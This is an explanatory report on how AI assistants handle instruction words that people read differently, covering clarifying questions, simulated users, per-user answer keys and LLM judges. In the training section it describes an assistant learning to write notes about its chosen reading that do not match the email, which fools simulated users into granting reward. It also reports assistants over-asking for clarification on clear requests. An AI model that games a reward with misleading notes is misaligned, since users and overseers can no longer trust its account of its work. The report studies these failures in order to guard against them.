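On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. A model that had only imitated example conversations never asked. Because only about 16% of the questions in the data set are ambiguous, most of the trained model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. In 100 questions, it would request clarification on about 14 that needed it and 22 that didn't.

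The method requires a label for whether each request is ambiguous. For instruction words, a developer could base the label on how much judgments differ between people, using a measure like the between-person part of DELTA.

### Training the assistant to expose its choice

If an assistant shows several versions, its reward can be the share of users whose reading is among them, minus a penalty for each word. Saparina and Lapata use a similar reward for finding valid answers, but they count every valid answer equally. Weighting each reading by how many people hold it stops the assistant from being rewarded for readings that nobody has.

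Suppose the assistant has written the formal email to Dana, which covers 50% of users. It gains a point for each additional 1% of users it covers and loses a point for each extra word. It should add the brief version, which gains 30 points and takes 8 words, but not the warm version, which gains 20 points and takes 23 words. If it lost only half a point per word, it should include all three. For a 300-word summary, even at a tenth of a point per word, a second version is worthwhile only if more than 30% of users want it.

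This reward gives no credit for a note such as "I can also make it shorter or friendlier", because the note contains no alternative email. To train the assistant to write such notes, a developer could again simulate the next turn, score the final output that the user accepts, and subtract a penalty if she had to reply to get it. Some simulated users should skip the note, as real users do, or the reward for writing one will be too high.

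An assistant could also learn to write notes that sound informative but don't match the text. If it says that an email is brief and then writes four paragraphs, a simulated user who believes the note may accept the email anyway. The developer can guard against this by having another model identify the reading from the email alone, and giving no reward when the note gives a different one.

### What simulated users get wrong

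Most of these methods rely on simulated users, because real people can't take part in the many thousands of conversations that training requires. When an instruction contains a divergent term, the simulated user's reading of that term also determines which outputs earn a reward.

Simulated users are often too helpful. In customer-service tests reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they were uniformly polite and volunteered all the relevant information at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real people's. Assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

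A simulated user who always answers clearly can make questions look more valuable than they are. With such a user, asking about the email to Dana adds 50 points of accuracy. If only 60% of real users give a usable answer, asking adds 30 points, which is no more than the penalty a question should carry.

A simulated user who interprets a key word the same way the assistant does causes the opposite error. Suppose a developer tells a language model to play someone who wants a professional email, and both the model and the assistant take "professional" to mean formal. The simulated user will accept the formal email every time, so asking a question won't improve accuracy. If training penalizes questions at all, the assistant will learn not to ask. The training results will look excellent because they include no users who meant something else by "professional."

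No study here measures how often this happens with instruction words, but *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) provides related evidence. It compared how models and people rated everyday events, for example on how responsible someone was for a breakup. The models came fairly close to the average human rating but captured the variation between people poorly. Adding personality traits and demographic details to the prompt brought one model's ratings about 11% closer to the human distribution. At most eight people rated each event, so the human variation is also a rough estimate.

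*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. When a model merely played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which was no clear benefit. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. On an automated benchmark, the simulator trained on real messages helped most with open-ended work, including creative writing and editing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Using a larger model to play the user didn't close the gap.

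However, a simulator that writes realistic messages may still interpret words differently from real users. Suh and colleagues gave each simulated user a goal that a language model had summarised from a real conversation. One example, "rewriting a text concisely", doesn't specify how short the text should be, so the simulator and the models that score the conversation each have to decide.

A safer approach is to give each simulated user a specific hidden reading, such as "at most 60 words", much as Dutta and colleagues give theirs a set of preferences. The readings and their frequencies should come from real people. Berant and colleagues' method allows for unequal frequencies, but in practice they treated all interpretations as equally likely. Suppose 90% of users mean "formal", but training splits simulated users equally among three readings. Asking then seems to raise the chance of using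 the right reading by 67 percentage points when it really raises it by 10, so the assistant learns to ask too often.

It may be difficult to make a simulated user write realistic messages and also keep to a chosen reading of a word. Simulators trained on real conversations behave more like people but are harder to adapt to a new user profile, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). A developer who tells such a simulator to want a brief email would need to check that it rejects a formal one.

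## Testing whether a policy works

A tester who has only the request for a "professional" email and the formal email to Dana can't tell whether the assistant did well, because that email is right for a user who meant formal and wrong for one who meant brief. A request for exactly 50 words is easier to test. Everyone who makes it wants the same thing, so a program can check the result.

Testers often ask several people and treat the most common answer as the correct one. In the 50–30–20 example, an assistant that always writes formally would get a perfect score while misreading half its users. An assistant that correctly worked out that a user wanted a brief email would lose marks. Asking experts instead wouldn't help much, since *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* found that experts disagree too.

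Khurana and colleagues list seven things to test when a model deals with subjective material, including whether it recognises that judgments differ, whether it includes minority views, and whether it conveys them without making its answer harder to use. After examining 64 papers, they concluded that researchers have neglected the last of these three and rarely study how the seven interact. The aims can conflict, because a response that lists every view may overload the reader. A test of an assistant should therefore measure users' effort as well as the assistant's accuracy.

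### An answer key for each user

Each user has to supply her own answer key before she sees any of the assistant's work. A test could have four steps:

1. The testers choose the words. They mix divergent terms, such as "professional" and "short", with settled ones, such as "exactly 50 words".
2. They record each person's reading. A participant sees six sample emails about an unrelated matter, two of them formal, two brief and two warm. She marks every sample she would call professional, then picks her favourite.
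3. They run each policy. The participant makes several requests, a different policy handles each one, and she answers any questions the assistant asks.
4. The same participant judges the results. She says whether the first complete email is professional in the sense she meant, then asks for changes until she has one she would send.

For "short", the samples would differ in length, and the longest one she marks would show roughly where her threshold lies.

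Testers should check that people agree on the meaning of the terms the test treats as settled, as *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* did by having five annotators judge its exact-count instructions. They should also include phrases that sound vague but have an agreed meaning. For example, nearly everyone takes "about even" to mean 50%, so an assistant that asks what it means is probably reacting to how the phrase sounds rather than to any disagreement among users.

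Testers are likely to learn more by showing people samples than by asking what they value in general, because a participant who says she values professionalism has told them very little about the email she wants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to AI responses. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The importance people attached to general qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how they weighted length. Brevity wasn't among those qualities, though, which makes the comparison slightly unfair.

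Marking the samples could change the results, because a participant with no settled reading of the word may form one as she compares them. To check for this, the testers could have half of the participants mark the samples only after judging the assistant's emails. They could also ask everyone to mark the samples again a few days later to measure their consistency. If participants repeat their marks 88% of the time, the rate at which people repeated their answers in Marti and colleagues' study, then an assistant that matches 88% of their marks agrees with them about as well as they agree with themselves.

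Such a test doesn't have to be expensive. In Dong and colleagues' study of speech policies, each participant judged 20 cases under two policies for $6, typically in 18 minutes. At that rate, testing 20 words with 30 people per word would cost about $1,800, though trying out an assistant would take longer than judging written cases.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test subjective instruction words against interpretations that real users recorded in advance. The closest is probably the TED experiment in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, but its crowd workers saw dictionary definitions of words such as "professional" beside the questions, which would tend to hide differences in how the workers use those words. The workers also judged possible side effects of an edit and never said what they would want from a professional email.

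### What to measure

Someone who doesn't know what the participant marked or which policy wrote the email matches the email to the most similar sample. That match and the participant's verdict together give four possible outcomes.

| | She accepts the email | She rejects the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fits the reading she recorded | Success | Poor writing, or she has changed her mind |
| It doesn't fit | She is flexible, inattentive or has changed her mind | A misreading that she notices |

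The **misreading rate** covers both outcomes in the bottom row:

misreading rate = emails that don't fit the user's recorded reading / all emails.

The testers should also calculate this rate separately for each group of people who share a favourite sample. If the assistant misreads *m* of the *n* people in a group, the group's rate is *m*/*n*. The **worst-group rate** is the highest rate among the groups. Testers could easily miss the problem if they grouped people by age or country instead.

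The **over-asking rate** is the share of requests containing only settled terms for which the assistant asks what the user means. An assistant can also over-ask about divergent terms. To detect this, the testers can have it write a second email without using the participant's answer. If she would happily send either email, the question wasn't worth asking.

The assistant should also ask questions more often as **measured disagreement** rises. Suppose the between-person part of the DELTA score is 0.02 for "exactly 50 words", 0.3 for "short", 0.5 for "balanced" and 0.7 for "professional", and the assistant asks for clarification on 1%, 20%, 10% and 40% of requests respectively. In five of the six pairs of terms, the assistant asks more often about the term people disagree about more. This gives a score of 83%, compared with about 50% for asking at random. The tasks should have similar stakes,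 because stakes also affect how often an assistant should ask.

To find out whether the disagreement measured in a test predicts trouble in real use, a developer could check whether users rewrite more of the assistant's work when their instructions include the words that divided people in the test. Dong and colleagues cite a similar check, a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal in which a language model scored prediction-market contracts for clarity. In pairs where traders later disputed only one contract, the scores identified the disputed one about 75% of the time.

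When the assistant states its reading in a note, testers can remove the note and ask someone to identify the reading from the email alone. The **match rate** is the share of emails where this person picks the reading in the note. With three readings to choose from, guessing would be right a third of the time, so a match rate of 80% is about 70% of the way from guessing to perfect ((0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33)).

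**User effort** is the total time a participant spends reading notes, answering questions, and checking and correcting drafts before she has an email she would send. Testers should keep a separate count of people who give up, because otherwise an assistant that drives users away quickly would seem to save them time.

### A good average with a badly served group

The invented results below are for 100 people who each ask for a professional email. They are grouped by the sample they liked best, but some also marked other samples as professional. For example, 8 of the 20 people who prefer warm emails also marked the formal one as professional, so a formal default is wrong for only 12 of them. As before, a silent misreading takes a user 100 seconds to correct, a question takes 30, a note takes 5 and a correction after a note takes 40.

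| Policy | Misread, formal (50 people) | Misread, brief (30) | Misread, warm (20) | Misreading rate | Worst-group rate | Average time | Average time, warm group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal default | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30% | 60% | 30 s | 60 s |
| Formal default with a note | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30% | 60% | 17 s | 29 s |
| Inference from context | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15% | 70% | 15 s | 70 s |
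| Clarifying question | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 50 s | 50 s |

Inference from context has the lowest misreading rate and takes the least time on average, but it works worst for the warm group. The assistant may have learned that people who write short drafts want brief emails, which is true of most of them but not of this group. A developer who saw only the averages would choose this policy and might never discover the problem.

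The note doesn't change how often the first email is wrong, so the misreading rate doesn't capture its benefit. If everyone reads the note, it saves people in the warm group an average of 31 seconds each. Asking treats the three groups equally but takes the most time overall. The note takes only two seconds longer than inference on average, and less than half as long for the warm group, so a developer could reasonably choose it.

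Real results for small groups would be uncertain. If the assistant misreads 14 of 20 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so the gap between 14 and 12 could easily be chance. A test would need about 250 participants to include 50 who prefer warm emails. The misreading rate for the worst-served group also tends to look too high, because testers pick whichever group happened to do worst. They can avoid this by identifying that group in half of the data and measuring its rate in the other half.

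### When a model does the judging

Developers often have a language model judge outputs because people are slow and expensive. If the model interprets "professional" as formal, it will approve every formal email, even when the user meant something else. Giving the model each user's marked samples instead of the word alone should help, but the model still has to decide which sample an email resembles.

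A judge is usually checked by measuring how often it agrees with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail when more than one rating is defensible. Suppose ten people and a judge all think the warm email could reasonably be called either professional or unprofessional. If they have to choose one, the people may all choose "unprofessional" and the judge "professional". The judge's measured agreement with the people is then zero, although they all hold the same view.

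Guerdan and colleagues therefore distinguish a forced choice, where a rater picks one answer, from a response set, where the rater picks every answer they find reasonable. They tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. For each way of measuring agreement with people, they took the judge that scored best and checked how well it filtered outputs and estimated how many had a given quality.

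The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. Of the outputs a model called not fluent when it had to choose, it would also have accepted about 10% to 53% as fluent, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement for this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

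Comparing response sets was a better way to choose a judge than any comparison of forced choices. Collecting a sample of only 100 ratings in both formats worked almost as well as collecting response sets throughout. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and they repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions. The models are old by now, but a better model still can't recover information missing from the ratings.

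They make four recommendations:

- Where possible, tell raters exactly what to do when several answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option.
- Otherwise, let raters choose every reasonable answer.
- If forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample.
- If forced choices are all there is, compare the full spread of people's ratings with the judge's.

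In a test of words that mean different things to different people, the instructions can explain when to answer "maybe", but they shouldn't define the word being tested, such as "professional". A definition would make the ratings agree by removing the differences the test is meant to study. Letting participants mark every acceptable sample follows the second recommendation.

#### Disagreement among judges

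*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how ambiguous a rule is by how much interpreters disagree when they apply it. Several interpreters decide whether the same response complies with the rule, and the researchers calculate the entropy of their verdicts, much as Intent-Sim does with simulated users' answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, the entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. Five interpreters who split four to one give 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The rule's score is the average over many responses.

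The researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude and had five language models apply them to real conversations with chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them. The researchers also tested the five rules that produced the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, usually reduced the disagreement.

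A model also rewrote ambiguous rules. One model played 12 interpreters, each following a different method of interpretation. The entropy of a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after it was reworded to include the instruction "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

Lower entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule still means the same thing. One rule originally required responses to discourage and oppose torture. Rewriting it to forbid only promoting or condoning torture lowered its entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning, but this example shows that a rule can become clearer because it requires less. Similarly, replacing "professional" with "formal" would make judges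 agree more, but the assistant would then misread every user who meant something else by "professional".

All the interpreters were models, so the entropy measures disagreement among models, not people. This makes it better for finding unreliable judging instructions than for deciding which words are divergent.

#### The same criteria with different results

A developer might replace the word "professional" with a list of criteria, such as courtesy, brevity and correct spelling. The list doesn't settle whether a long, courteous email is more professional than a short, blunt one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this gap matters.

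The researchers began with pairs of AI responses and records of which one was preferred. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, and the researchers selected up to 30 of them as a "constitution". For each principle, a model then voted for the response it favoured or marked the principle as not applicable. Finally, an "executor" used the constitution to choose between the two responses. One executor was a language model that read the whole constitution and chose a response directly, while another counted the votes.

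Across three data sets and six models, the two executors chose the same response 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 78% after the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote others. At that point, the model matched the recorded choices 65.5% of the time and the count matched them 64.6% of the time, yet the two disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs. Two judges can therefore be about equally accurate and still favour different outputs.

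The 73% figure comes from comparing a model with a counting rule, so it doesn't measure how often people disagree about a constitution. In a separate comparison, different models agreed about 73% of the time on which response a single principle favoured. When the researchers ran one model again, it gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models probably came from inconsistency rather than different understandings of the principle.

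Clifford and colleagues recommend evaluating a constitution together with whatever applies it. A developer testing an assistant should publish the criteria, the judge and the rule for combining scores, then repeat the judging with the same model and with a different one. If the top-scoring policy changes, people need to judge the outputs.

### Checks for each policy

For a population default, the misreading rate for each group matters most, and the participants should resemble the assistant's users. A developer can run some other checks without participants. For example, if the published default for "short" is 80 words, a program can count the words in each response. The developer can also check that the same request produces a similar result whoever makes it.

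A test of whether the assistant infers meaning from context should change only the context. The testers can repeat a request with another user's past emails attached, and the output should change if the two users recorded different readings of the word. It shouldn't change if the testers alter only a user's nationality or add grammatical mistakes to her request. If the assistant also gives probabilities, the testers can compare them with the recorded readings. For example, among users it gives a 77% chance of meaning "brief", about 77% should have marked the brief samples.

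The over-asking rate and the link between asking and measured disagreement show whether the assistant asks clarifying questions at the right times. Testers must also check that the output follows the user's answer. Dutta and colleagues' counts of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions can help explain a poor result. Simulated users are a convenient way to find obvious faults in long conversations, but the final test needs people, because a simulated user may share the assistant's reading of the word.

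When the assistant adds a note saying which reading it chose, a high match rate shows that the note is accurate, but not that anyone read it. Testers can ask participants afterwards which reading the assistant used, and measure how long those who wanted a different one took to get it. If the assistant shows several versions, testers should count how many participants find one that fits their recorded reading, and measure how long all participants take to choose.

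### Why satisfaction ratings can mislead

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but their average can hide that a policy serves one group badly. Suppose users in the invented example give 5 out of 5 when the assistant reads them correctly and 2 when it doesn't. Inferring the meaning from context looks slightly better than asking, with an average of 4.55 against 4.4. But among people who prefer warm emails, inference averages only 2.9, and asking still averages 4.4.

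Ratings also vary with things unrelated to the key word in the instruction. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt and found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely associated with ratings as their text-based measures of the qualities people had said they valued. Those measures were rough, and an association doesn't show that length caused a higher rating. But if one policy produces longer emails, a tester can't tell from ratings alone whether users liked its interpretation of "professional" or just the extra length.

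Ratings can even rise while people check less carefully, which happened when Zheng and colleagues' assistant asked questions before answering. A user may also be satisfied with a formal email because she never considered that the assistant could have written a warm one. After she rates the email, the testers can show her unlabeled formal, brief and warm versions side by side and ask which she would send to Dana.
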